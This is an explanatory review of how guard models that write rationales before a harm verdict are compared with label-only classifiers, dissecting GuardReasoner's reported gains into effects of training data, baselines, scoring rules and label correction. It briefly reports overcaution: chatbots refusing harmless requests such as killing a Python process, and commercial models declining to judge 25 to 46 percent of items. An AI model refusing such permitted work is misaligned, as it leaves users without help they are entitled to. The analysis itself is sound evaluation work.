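# Separating the Effect of Reasoning from Model Size, Training Data and Compute in Guard Model Comparisons

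## Guard models, rationales and how their accuracy is measured

A guard model is a language model that reads what a user sends to a chatbot, or what the chatbot answers, and labels it harmful or harmless. Companies run one alongside the chatbot so that the application can block a harmful prompt or replace a harmful answer with a refusal. Early guard models gave little besides the label. Since 2025, many new ones write a rationale, a passage of reasoning about the case, before giving the label. Their developers report higher accuracy than conventional classifiers reach. But these guards often differ from older ones in other ways too. They may use a different base model, more training data, a stronger model's help in training, or more computation on each input. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the reasoning itself.

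Some guard models also label whether the chatbot's answer is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why this needs a separate label. If a user asks "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, a chatbot might explain the command or mistakenly decline to discuss violence. Both answers are harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes the useful answer from the mistaken refusal.

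### One exchange, two kinds of guard

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that answers, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The guard model receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. The correct output for the user's question is the single word "safe". For the chatbot's answer, it is "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning. This final label is the verdict, and a guard trained to give it without a rationale is a label-only guard.

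A reasoning guard gets much the same input. The best-known one is GuardReasoner, from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), and it was still the main comparison for *RealGuard* (2026) a year and a half later. Its instruction, printed on the Hugging Face page *GuardReasoner 3B*, sets three tasks (prompt harm, refusal, response harm) and adds "You must think step by step." In an invented example for the tiger exchange, it might reason that the user wants to buy an exotic animal, which can be legal, so the request is harmless; that the assistant recommends theft, which is a crime; and that the assistant went along with the request and did not refuse. These steps are the rationale, and the three labels follow them. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the largest GuardReasoner generates about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, against 17 for a label-only guard of the same size.

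The difference is easy to write down. Let $x$ be the whole input, $y$ the verdict and $r$ the rationale. A label-only guard with parameters $\theta$ computes

$$P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A reasoning guard gives a probability to the rationale and the verdict together:

$$P_\theta(r, y \mid x) = P_\theta(r \mid x)\,P_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The guard generates the rationale $r$ token by token, then generates the verdict $y$ from both the input $x$ and $r$. If the guard samples its tokens at random, two runs on the same input can produce different rationales and therefore different verdicts.

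Researchers often want a score between 0 and 1 as well as a verdict. In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability of the first output token can serve as the score. When a guard writes a rationale first, the overall probability of a verdict $y$ on an input $x$ is $\sum_r P_\theta(r \mid x)\,P_\theta(y \mid x, r)$, a sum over every rationale $r$ the guard could write, which nobody can compute in full. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) use only the rationale the model did write. They let the model finish it, append the opening of the answer field, and compare the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. For a score without reasoning, they append the same opening directly to the prompt. The score of a reasoning guard is therefore usually $P_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ for a single $r$, which is the probability the guard assigns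 to the verdict given the one rationale it wrote.

### How developers train them

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a general language model, the base model, and adjusts its parameters until it gives high probability to the desired output for each training example. For a label-only guard the desired output is the label, and the quantity to minimise is $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$. For a reasoning guard it is

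$$-\log P_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The loss is a sum over tokens, and a rationale may have hundreds of tokens while the verdict has only a handful. Most of the loss terms therefore concern how to write the rationale, so two guards that train on the same labelled examples can receive quite different training.

Existing safety datasets contain labels but no rationales, so developers use distillation, in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the rationales and the smaller guard learns to reproduce them. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Both teams gave the teacher the correct labels along with the conversation, so it was explaining a known answer. When Sreedhar and colleagues read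 100 of the resulting rationales by hand, they found repeated phrases, needless length and explicit mentions of the supplied answer, which the teacher was supposed to leave out. They filtered out such rationales using pattern rules and a second language model as judge, then regenerated them.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, can follow as a second stage. It trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. To make the pairs, Liu and colleagues sample several outputs for each training example and keep the examples on which the guard is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They take one correct output $(r^+, y^+)$ and one incorrect output $(r^-, y^-)$ and minimise

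$$-\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^+, y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^-, y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the guard from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how closely the guard must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the guard makes the correct output more likely, and the incorrect one less likely, than the copy does. Liu and colleagues added the weight $\alpha$, which gives more influence to examples that the guard gets wrong more often. An output counts as correct, and is therefore preferred, if it ends in the right label, even if its argument is poor.

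### The test sets

Six public test sets recur in this literature. The counts below are for the versions that Liu and colleagues use, except for XSTest, whose counts come from Rao and colleagues.

| Test set | Material | Question for the guard | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real users' prompts to a chatbot | Is the prompt toxic? | 2,853 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Passages from the web and from language models | Does the text fall into a category of undesired content? | 1,680 |
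| WildGuardTest | Synthetic prompts with responses, many of them adversarial | Is the prompt harmful? Is the response harmful? Is it a refusal? | 1,756; 1,768; 1,777 |
| BeaverTails | Responses to provocative prompts | Is the response harmful? | 3,021 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, and responses to such requests | Is the prompt harmful? Is the response harmful? | 239; 602 |
| XSTest | Responses to prompts that test for excessive caution | Is the response harmful? Is it a refusal? | 446; 449 |

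*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes its prompts from the public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% are toxic, and a small share are jailbreaks, which try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. The OpenAI set, from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *BeaverTails* (2023) contains red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke bad answers. According to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), it also includes human judgements of how harmless the responses are. *HarmBench* (2024) began as a standard test of attacks on chatbots and of chatbots' ability to refuse, and guard developers later reused its material. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether chatbots refuse safe requests that look like unsafe ones. Rao and colleagues added responses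 to its prompts and had people label them.

All of these labels can be disputed. Three people labelled each item in WildGuardTest, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. The final label is the majority's, after a further check against GPT-4. Inan and colleagues also point out that each test set has its own list of harm categories, so a guard can lose points for following the rules it learned in training. Conversely, WildGuardTest shares its sources and definitions with the training set WildGuardTrain, which gives a guard trained on WildGuardTrain an advantage on the test.

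The "average F1" reported for similar guards in two papers may not be comparable, because the averages can weight test sets differently. Liu and colleagues weight each set by its size, so ToxicChat makes up about 41% of their average for prompts and BeaverTails about 39% of their average for responses. Sreedhar and colleagues weight every set equally.

### From verdicts to scores

Take 1,000 invented items, 100 of them harmful, and a guard with these results:

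| | Guard flags the item | Guard passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake: 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

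$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 71.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. For refusal detection the calculation is the same, with refusals in the place of harmful items.

Plain accuracy here is 93.5%, only 3.5 points above what a guard would score by flagging nothing. Markov and colleagues met this problem when they audited their human labellers. Harmful items were so rare that agreement on the harmless ones dominated the results, so they switched to F1 on samples rich in harmful content.

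F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common harmful items are in the test set. If the same guard is given 10,000 items, again with 100 harmful ones, its recall is still 80% and its false-positive rate still 5%, but it now raises 495 false alarms. Precision drops to about 14% and F1 to about 24. Harmful items can be far rarer in real traffic. Of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm. This is why Chegini and colleagues argue that a deployed guard often has to keep its false-positive rate below 1%, and they therefore report recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

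That measure requires the score between 0 and 1. A guard normally flags an item when its score passes 0.5, and raising this threshold makes it flag fewer harmful and harmless items. Recall at 1% false positives is the recall when the threshold is just high enough that at most 1% of harmless items exceed it. In the first example, the guard may flag at most 9 of the 900 harmless items. If 35 of the 100 harmful items score above the new threshold, the result is 35%. The threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless items, so a guard that makes few mistakes can have a good F1 but a poor recall at 1% false positives if it gives the harmless items it wrongly flags scores close to 1.

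Sampling adds some noise to all these figures, because a guard can reach a different verdict when it generates a new rationale. Sreedhar and colleagues generate four outputs per item and average the results. Their F1 on the standard safety test sets typically has a standard deviation below half a point between runs. This figure is useful for judging small gains, but it doesn't include the variation that would come from training the guard again.

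### The question as a counterfactual

When a reasoning guard beats a label-only guard, isolating the effect of reasoning requires knowing what the same model, with the same data and compute, would have scored without the rationale. That version of the guard may not exist. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) raises the possibility that the field has never established a need for reasoning in this task. Researchers can test for that need directly with a same-base comparison, in which they train one base model twice on the same examples, once with rationales and once without. Sreedhar and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

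Most published comparisons set a new guard against guards that other teams released earlier, and then up to five things can differ besides the rationale:

1. The base model, which may be larger, newer or simply better before any safety training.
2. The training data: how many examples, how accurate their labels are, and how closely their definition of harm matches the test sets'.
3. The teacher, whose knowledge of what counts as harmful reaches the guard through the rationales.
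4. The training procedure, for instance a DPO stage on hard examples after fine-tuning, or more passes over the data.
5. The compute at inference, since every extra token costs time and money that a label-only guard could spend in some other way.

The base model, data and procedure are fairly easy to hold fixed with enough hardware. The teacher and the inference compute are harder, because adding rationales changes both. Removing the rationales from the training set also removes the teacher's explanations of why each example is harmful. Some of the benefit might therefore come from training on those explanations, whether or not the guard writes its own.

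Researchers can compare the same guard with and without the rationale, but the label-only version then also uses much less compute. Alternatively, they can keep the compute budget the same and use a bigger model for the label-only version. A rationale could easily improve accuracy in the first comparison but give no advantage over the bigger label-only model in the second.

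## What else differs when a reasoning guard beats a classifier

The best-known result in favour of reasoning guards is GuardReasoner's. On 13 test sets, Liu and colleagues measured an average F1 of 84.09 for its largest version, with 8 billion parameters, and 63.25 for Llama Guard 3 8B, a label-only guard from Meta. Both guards start from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so a better base model can't explain the gap of 20.84 points. But the two guards also differ in training data, training procedure and the tasks they can perform, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A gap almost as large separates two other guards that share a base model and write no rationale.

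### GuardReasoner's training pipeline

Liu and colleagues began with four public datasets that other teams had labelled: WildGuardTrain (86,759 examples), BeaverTails (27,186), Nvidia's Aegis (10,798) and ToxicChat (2,801). They gave GPT-4o the correct labels and had it write a rationale for each of the 127,544 examples. They told it to think step by step, keep every step as small as possible and make the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The rationales average 3.6 steps. They then fine-tuned the base model on this data for three epochs.

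To find more varied hard examples for the DPO stage, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three more guards, each on WildGuardTrain and two of the three smaller datasets, and pooled the examples on which any of the four guards gave both correct and incorrect verdicts. They then trained the 8B guard for two passes over the resulting set of roughly 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect outputs. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 as Meta had released it, with none of this additional training.

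### A label-only guard with nearly the same score

WildGuard 7B, the guard that Rao and colleagues released along with WildGuardTrain, answers with three labels and nothing else. In Liu and colleagues' results it comes close behind GuardReasoner:

| Guard | Writes a rationale | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |
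| WildGuard 7B | no | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | yes | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |

So 18.71 of the 20.84 points appear without reasoning, and GuardReasoner adds the remaining 2.13. WildGuard is a good comparison because WildGuardTrain makes up 68% of GuardReasoner's training set.

The 2.13-point difference still can't be attributed to reasoning alone. WildGuard starts from a different base model, Mistral 7B. It made two passes over its data where GuardReasoner made three, and it did not train on the other 40,785 examples GuardReasoner used. The difference understates the effect of reasoning if Mistral 7B is the better base for this task, and overstates it if the extra examples help. A controlled estimate needs a comparison between guards built on the same base model. Liu and colleagues trained a label-only guard for this purpose, but it scored far below WildGuard.

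The table also slightly overstates WildGuard's average. For refusals on XSTest, Liu and colleagues entered 94.7, which is WildGuard's score for response harm on that test set. Rao and colleagues report 92.8 for refusals. With the correct score, WildGuard's average drops to about 81.8.

The choice of base model seems to matter little here. Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard on five other base models, including Llama 3 8B, the direct predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores for that version average about 81.7 under Liu and colleagues' weighting. Llama Guard 2 is also built on Llama 3 8B, but its scores average about 62.2. Both guards are label-only, so rationales can't explain the 19.5-point difference. The training examples, their labels and the output format could all have contributed to it.

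The average gives each of the three tasks equal weight, so refusal detection alone accounts for 11.2 of the headline's 20.84 points. Llama Guard has no refusal label, so Rao and colleagues scored its first two versions by counting a response as a refusal whenever the guard labeled it safe. Under this rule, a helpful answer about stopping a Python process counts as a refusal. Llama Guard 2 scored 53.8 on WildGuardTest's refusals this way. Liu and colleagues' table gives Llama Guard 3 a score of 54.29, which suggests that they used the same rule. A program that labeled every response a refusal would score 50.3.

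More than half of the headline gap therefore comes from a task that Llama Guard 3 was not designed to do. On the two harm tasks alone, GuardReasoner leads Llama Guard 3 by 14.4 points and WildGuard by 3.2. Leaving out the other task is fairer to reasoning in one respect, because GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard, which outputs only labels, rises from about a tenth of its lead over Llama Guard 3 to over a fifth.

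### Training data that resembles the tests

Most of GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard comes from three test sets. It scores 8.0 points higher on ToxicChat, 5.8 higher on SafeRLHF and 3.2 higher on BeaverTails. Weighted by size, these contribute 1.99 points of its 2.13-point overall lead. On the other test sets, the two guards are mostly within a point of each other, but GuardReasoner leads by 2.8 points on WildGuardTest's responses and WildGuard leads by 7 points on HarmBench's prompts.

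GuardReasoner trained on the training splits of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and WildGuard did not. SafeRLHF, a set of 2,000 responses with human labels, belongs with these two datasets because it shares its prompts with BeaverTails. Training on such splits is normal practice and does not mean training on test items. But the splits resemble their test sets, just as WildGuardTrain resembles WildGuardTest, and a guard can benefit from that resemblance whether or not it reasons.

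Two results from Rao and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. They tested BeaverDam, a label-only guard whose developers fine-tuned an early 7B Llama model only on BeaverTails. It scores 89.9 on BeaverTails and 72.1 on SafeRLHF, about two points above GuardReasoner 8B on each, despite its older base model. On WildGuardTest's responses, it scores only 63.4. They also removed the 1,888 prompts written by real chatbot users, roughly 2% of the total, from WildGuard's training set. WildGuard's score on ToxicChat, which also consists of real users' prompts, dropped from 70.8 to 60.5.

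Liu and colleagues report an experiment of their own on training data. They fine-tuned GuardReasoner on four training sets of increasing size and measured the average F1 on prompts, before the DPO stage. They present it as a study of scale, but the gaps between the set sizes match whole datasets exactly, so each smaller set is the full one with a single dataset left out:

| Training examples | Dataset left out | 1B | 3B | 8B |
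|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,358 | BeaverTails | 76.09 | 77.70 | 77.83 |
| 116,746 | Aegis | 78.51 | 79.16 | 80.21 |
| 124,743 | ToxicChat | 78.22 | 79.48 | 80.13 |
| 127,544 | none | 78.57 | 80.00 | 80.35 |

Leaving BeaverTails out of the training data lowers the 8B guard's score by 2.52 points to 77.83, slightly below WildGuard's 77.99, even though the guard still writes a rationale for every prompt. So on prompts, this one extra dataset is enough to account for the fine-tuned guard's whole lead over WildGuard. Aegis has almost no effect at 8B, perhaps because WildGuardTrain already contains prompts from the collection Aegis draws on.

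GuardReasoner's 8-point lead on the ToxicChat test set must come mostly from something other than matching training data. Leaving out ToxicChat's training split lowers the 8B guard's average score by only 0.22 points, even though ToxicChat has the largest weight in that average. Reasoning, the BeaverTails data and the extra passes over the training set are all possible sources of the lead.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* trains a guard that cannot reason on the labels in GuardReasoner's training set. The guard is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a type of model that reads the whole input at once and outputs only a classification. It reaches an average F1 of 82.90, and 81.43 with a quarter of the examples. Both scores are within three points of GuardReasoner 8B's, although the encoder is about a twentieth of the size.

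This comparison is also confounded because the encoder's pretraining is newer than that of the Llama models, so the paper claims only that a small classifier can be sufficient. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which compares guards for images as well as text, gives a similar warning about its results favouring label-only guards, because its two guards differ in base model and training objective.

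A guard also learns from its training set where the line between harmful and harmless falls, but a list of harm categories in the input can supply that information without any training. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning guard that reads such a list with each input. WildGuardTest was not among its training sources. On that test set's prompts, the guard scored 77.2, the same as an 8B version of Llama Guard. It did better on adversarial prompts (66.8 against 60.9) and worse on direct ones (84.5 against 87.2). Replacing the category list with WildGuardTest's own raised the same guard's score to 82.3, a gain of five points, which is more than twice GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard.

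### Model size

The three GuardReasoners average 81.75 at 1B parameters, 82.50 at 3B and 84.09 at 8B. Size doesn't explain the gap between GuardReasoner 8B and Llama Guard 3, which is just as large, but it matters when a new reasoning guard is compared with older, smaller classifiers. It also matters when the reasoning guard is the smaller model. GuardReasoner 1B scores within a quarter of a point of WildGuard 7B, and the 395-million-parameter encoder does at least as well with the same data and no rationale, so it's doubtful that GuardReasoner 1B's result shows reasoning can substitute for parameters.

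The trend across the three sizes is less regular than the averages suggest. Prompt F1 rises from 77.68 at 1B to 80.76 at 3B, but only to 81.09 at 8B, and responses show the same pattern. Most of the gain from 3B to 8B comes from refusal detection, where the 3B guard does unusually badly. It scores 80.31 on XSTest's refusals, against 91.34 for the 1B guard and 93.68 for the 8B guard. That test has about 450 items. Liu and colleagues report one trained model per size, so a dip like this could be due to chance in a single training run. If chance can change one score by that much, a two-point difference between two guards' averages also deserves some caution.

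### The teacher and the DPO stage

GPT-4o's rationales could contain knowledge that the labels alone do not, such as why a particular chemical is dangerous or which phrase marks a request as a jailbreak. It is hard to say how much this contributes. When GPT-4o acts as the guard and reasons step by step, it averages 78.62 in Liu and colleagues' tests, 5.47 points below GuardReasoner 8B, so GuardReasoner can't have got its accuracy by copying GPT-4o's unaided judgement. But GPT-4o was given the labels when it wrote the training rationales, and its explanation of a known answer can be better than the verdict it would have reached alone.

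RSafe offers indirect evidence because it was trained without a teacher model. Zheng and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning on about 10,000 labelled examples. The guard writes its own rationales, and training rewards it when the output has the required format and the verdict is correct. In their measurements on six test sets, RSafe's F1 averages 81.8 and GuardReasoner 8B's averages 82.1, so a reasoning guard can evidently reach this level without a stronger model's explanations. But RSafe has other advantages, including a different base model and training examples from the training splits of all six test sets, so the result doesn't settle how much GPT-4o contributed to GuardReasoner.

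The effect of the DPO stage is easier to measure, because Liu and colleagues scored their guards before and after it. The average score rises from 81.01 to 81.98 at 1B, from 81.94 to 82.61 at 3B and from 83.34 to 84.04 at 8B. The 84.04 comes from their ablation and differs slightly from the headline figure of 84.09. Of the 0.70-point gain at 8B, 0.25 comes from hard examples from the guard itself, and the rest comes from adding those from the three extra guards.

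That gain is a third of the 2.13-point lead over WildGuard, and it isn't clearly a benefit of reasoning. A label-only guard also gives mixed verdicts on borderline cases if it samples its answers, so a developer could collect hard examples from it in the same way. Liu and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning loss on during this stage to stop the model from degrading, so some of the gain may come from more training. The encoder in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* rose from 82.90 to 83.37 with only a longer training schedule. The same paper reports that a fine-tuning run without DPO reached 81.93, while the released GuardReasoner 1B scored 82.05 under the same scoring program.

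### How the scoring affects the gap

The gap between the same two guards can also differ between papers. Zheng and colleagues ran GuardReasoner 8B and Llama Guard 3 on samples from six of the datasets that Liu and colleagues had used. With each dataset weighted equally, GuardReasoner leads by 6.7 points in their results and by 14.8 in Liu and colleagues'. The results differ most on SafeRLHF, where Llama Guard 3 scores 89.0 in Zheng and colleagues' paper and 44.36 in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues reused a version from Rao and colleagues that contains only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response, so a guard gains nothing by judging the prompt alone. Zheng and colleagues drew their own sample, which was apparently much easier for Llama Guard 3.

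The instructions a model is given also affect its score, particularly for general-purpose models. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B guard to label the reasoning that chatbots write before they answer. It scores 91.8 on one half of their test set, and they advertise a lead of 15.8 points over GPT-4o, which scores 76.0 with Llama Guard 3's instructions. With the instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for their own guard, GPT-4o scores 87.8 and the lead shrinks to 4.0 points, so nearly twelve points of the advertised lead came from the wording of the prompt. The same change lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 81.6 to 73.7.

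Another problem with Liu and colleagues' comparison with commercial models is that these models often declined to judge an item, presumably because it contained harmful text. GPT-4o declined 36.81% of requests, and the other four models declined between 24.75% (GPT-4) and 45.92% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Liu and colleagues counted each declined request as a verdict of "harmful", or of "refusal" in the refusal task.

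Counting a declined request as a harmful verdict can only help the commercial model on a test set where every item is harmful, such as HarmBench's prompts, but it can greatly lower the model's score on ToxicChat, which has 362 harmful prompts and 2,491 harmless ones. If a model judged every prompt correctly but declined a tenth of the harmless ones, the rule would add 249 false alarms and reduce its F1 from 100 to 74.4. The rule can be reasonable in a real application, where an operator may well want to treat a declined request as a warning, but it makes the score an unreliable measure of how well the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same collection of test sets with a different prompt, which asked for one-word answers. Their scores average about 82.8 under Liu and colleagues' weighting, compared with Liu and colleagues' own result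 of 79.57.

None of this affects the comparison with Llama Guard 3, which always returns a label, but the correction of test labels does. Liu and colleagues suspected that some of GuardReasoner's apparent errors were mistakes in the test sets, which is plausible given how often human annotators disagree about harm. They had three people relabel a sample of the cases where the guard's verdict differed from the label, showed them the guard's verdict and rationale, and then rescored the guards. GuardReasoner 8B's F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, and Llama Guard 3's from 68.47 to 69.37. Across all three tasks, the gap between them widened from 20.84 to 25.3 points.

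The way cases were selected guarantees something like this. The review covered only items where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, so each change turned an error into a correct answer. Items where the guard agreed with a mistaken label were never reviewed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and that two equally good guards with independent errors each judge 80% of those 50 correctly. Reviewers check the first guard's disagreements and fix the 40 wrong labels they find there. The first guard gains 40 correct answers. The second gains 32 and loses 8, because it had agreed with the mistaken label on those 8. The first guard now scores 1.6 percentage points higher than the second, even though they are equally accurate.

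Showing reviewers the rationale probably adds to this, since a fluent argument for one answer can sway them on borderline cases. A fairer check would have people relabel a random sample, or every item that any of the guards got wrong, without seeing a verdict. The problem affects the corrected average of 90.98 but not the headline figure of 84.09, which uses the original labels. Liu and colleagues give no corrected score for WildGuard for comparison.

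## The same base model trained with and without rationales

In a same-base comparison, both guards share a base model and training examples, so these can't explain a difference in their scores. Three papers report such comparisons for guards that reason before the verdict, and their results range from a gain of almost 16 points to a loss of 7. Most of the disagreement comes from the label-only guards, some of which are much weaker than they should be.

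### Setting up a fair pair

A careful comparison takes six steps:

1. Choose a base model and a set of labelled examples.
2. Have a teacher write a rationale for each example. If a rationale fails the quality checks, drop the example from both training sets.
3. Write two target outputs for each example. For the chatbot that recommends stealing a tiger, the label-only guard's target is just the three labels: harmless request, no refusal, harmful response. The reasoning guard's target is the rationale followed by the same three labels.
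4. Fine-tune the base model on each set of targets, with the same number of passes over the data.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which control such things as the order of the examples.
6. Score all the guards on the same test items with the same program.

Some safety datasets label only the prompt or only the response. If the teacher fills in the missing labels while writing the rationales, the label-only guard has to train on those labels too. Otherwise, any benefit from the extra labels will look like an effect of reasoning.

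Identical training settings can also make the comparison unfair. The verdict makes up only around 7% of a typical GuardReasoner output, so a learning rate that suits long rationales may work poorly for short labels. Tuning the rate separately for each guard is safer. It also helps to compare the label-only guard with label-only guards that other teams trained on similar data. If it scores far lower than they do, it is probably a faulty baseline.

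### Results that disagree

| Paper | Base model | Label-only | With rationales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.71 | 81.01 | +6.30 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 | +9.20 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 | +15.86 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 80.7 | 83.0 | +2.3 |
| *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.07 |
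| | T5-base (220M) | 80.02 | 72.97 | −7.05 |

Sreedhar and colleagues average nine test sets of prompts and responses with equal weight and leave out refusals, so their scores are on a different scale from those in the other two papers. Those two papers use the same 13 test sets, three tasks and weighting, so their results for Llama 3.2 1B are directly comparable. Their scoring programs give results that differ by only 0.3 points on the released GuardReasoner 1B.

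The two reasoning guards built on that 1B model score almost the same, 81.01 and 81.35, but the two label-only guards are 6.71 points apart. So the papers disagree mainly about how well a 1B model does without rationales.

### GuardReasoner's weak baseline

Liu and colleagues trained two label-only guards at each size, "Baseline" on WildGuardTrain alone and "Baseline mix" on all four source datasets. They compared "Baseline mix" with GuardReasoner after it had trained on the rationales but before the DPO stage, so the gaps in the table don't include any effect of DPO. At 8B, the label-only run took 21 GPU-hours and the rationale run took 25, so it is unlikely that the baseline got too little training.

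The 1B gap is uncertain because the average that Liu and colleagues report for the mixed baseline, 74.71, doesn't match the three task scores beside it, which average 72.28. With the lower figure, the gain from rationales would be 8.73 points instead of 6.30.

At all three sizes the gap is large, and it grows with the model because the baseline gets worse. The mixed baseline loses more than seven points between 1B and 8B, while the reasoning guard gains 2.33. A larger Llama model should not be worse at learning the same labels. The 8B scores for each task show where the loss occurs:

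| 8B guard | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline mix | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Difference | +14.2 | +0.3 | +33.1 | +15.9 |

The guards trained with and without rationales score nearly the same on response harm. Refusal detection accounts for 11 of the 15.9 points between their averages, since each task makes up a third of the average. The 8B baseline trained only on WildGuardTrain scored 87.65 on refusals, and adding three more datasets lowered that score by 31 points. This put the mixed-data baseline level with Llama Guard 3, which has no refusal label. Liu and colleagues describe their two baselines as comparable, which can't be right for this task. If the mixed-data baseline had also scored 87.65 on refusals, its average would be 77.8 and the gain from rationales would fall to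 5.5 points.

Missing labels would explain this pattern. WildGuardTrain has labels for all three tasks, but BeaverTails has labels for response harm and ToxicChat for prompt toxicity. Aegis has safety labels, and its successor, AEGIS 2.0, seems to have no refusal labels either. When Sreedhar and colleagues asked their teacher to explain examples from AEGIS 2.0, they supplied labels only for prompt and response harm, whereas for WildGuardMix they also supplied a refusal label. If the original Aegis also lacks refusal labels, 40,785 of the 127,544 training examples (32%) had none.

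The rationale corpus has no such gaps, since every example in it has a verdict on all three tasks, according to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. GPT-4o probably supplied the missing labels when it wrote the rationales. The reasoning guard would then have trained on complete labels, while the mixed baseline trained on incomplete ones, perhaps with blanks or default values in the gaps. That fits both the near tie on response harm, for which BeaverTails supplies 27,186 labels, and the collapse on refusals.

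This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled missing labels. Other faults, such as datasets with conflicting output formats, could produce similar scores. The training sets may also have differed slightly, since only 2,801 of the 5,082 ToxicChat examples in the source data have rationales in the final corpus. But Liu and colleagues say the two guards used the same number of training examples, so the baseline may also have been trained without the other 2,281.

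Label-only guards can do better than the baseline at both ends of the size range. At 1B, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* trained a label-only guard on the completed labels from GuardReasoner's own corpus, and it reached 81.42. At 8B, the version of WildGuard that its developers built on Llama 3 scores about 81.7 under Liu and colleagues' weighting, 14 points above the mixed baseline and 1.6 below the fine-tuned GuardReasoner. Those 1.6 points also include the effect of GuardReasoner's additional training data. The 15.86-point gain therefore mostly reflects the baseline's poor performance.

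### A stronger baseline at 8B

Sreedhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for five passes over the WildGuardMix training set, once on the labels alone and once with filtered rationales from DeepSeek-R1. The label-only guard looks like a sound baseline, since it averages 83.2 on nine test sets, the same as WildGuard, which was trained on the same data.

Before any fine-tuning, the base model averages 77.4. Training on labels adds 5.8 points to that, and rationales add another 0.9. The small average gain hides some large differences between test sets:

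| Test set | Label-only | With rationales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |
| XSTest, responses | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.9 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 77.1 | 78.5 | +1.4 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 71.7 | 72.5 | +0.8 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 |
| AEGIS 2.0, prompts | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0 |
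| JailbreakBench, responses | 86.1 | 85.0 | −1.1 |
| AEGIS 2.0, responses | 81.2 | 77.0 | −4.2 |

The reasoning guard scores higher on four test sets and lower on five. Its average gain comes entirely from OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, and on the other seven sets the label-only guard leads by an average of 0.7 points. Sreedhar and colleagues describe OpenAI Moderation and XSTest as harder and adversarial, but Liu and colleagues, who use both, list neither as containing adversarial prompts. Another possible explanation is that rationales help when a test set defines harmful content differently from the training data, as OpenAI Moderation does with its own list of categories.

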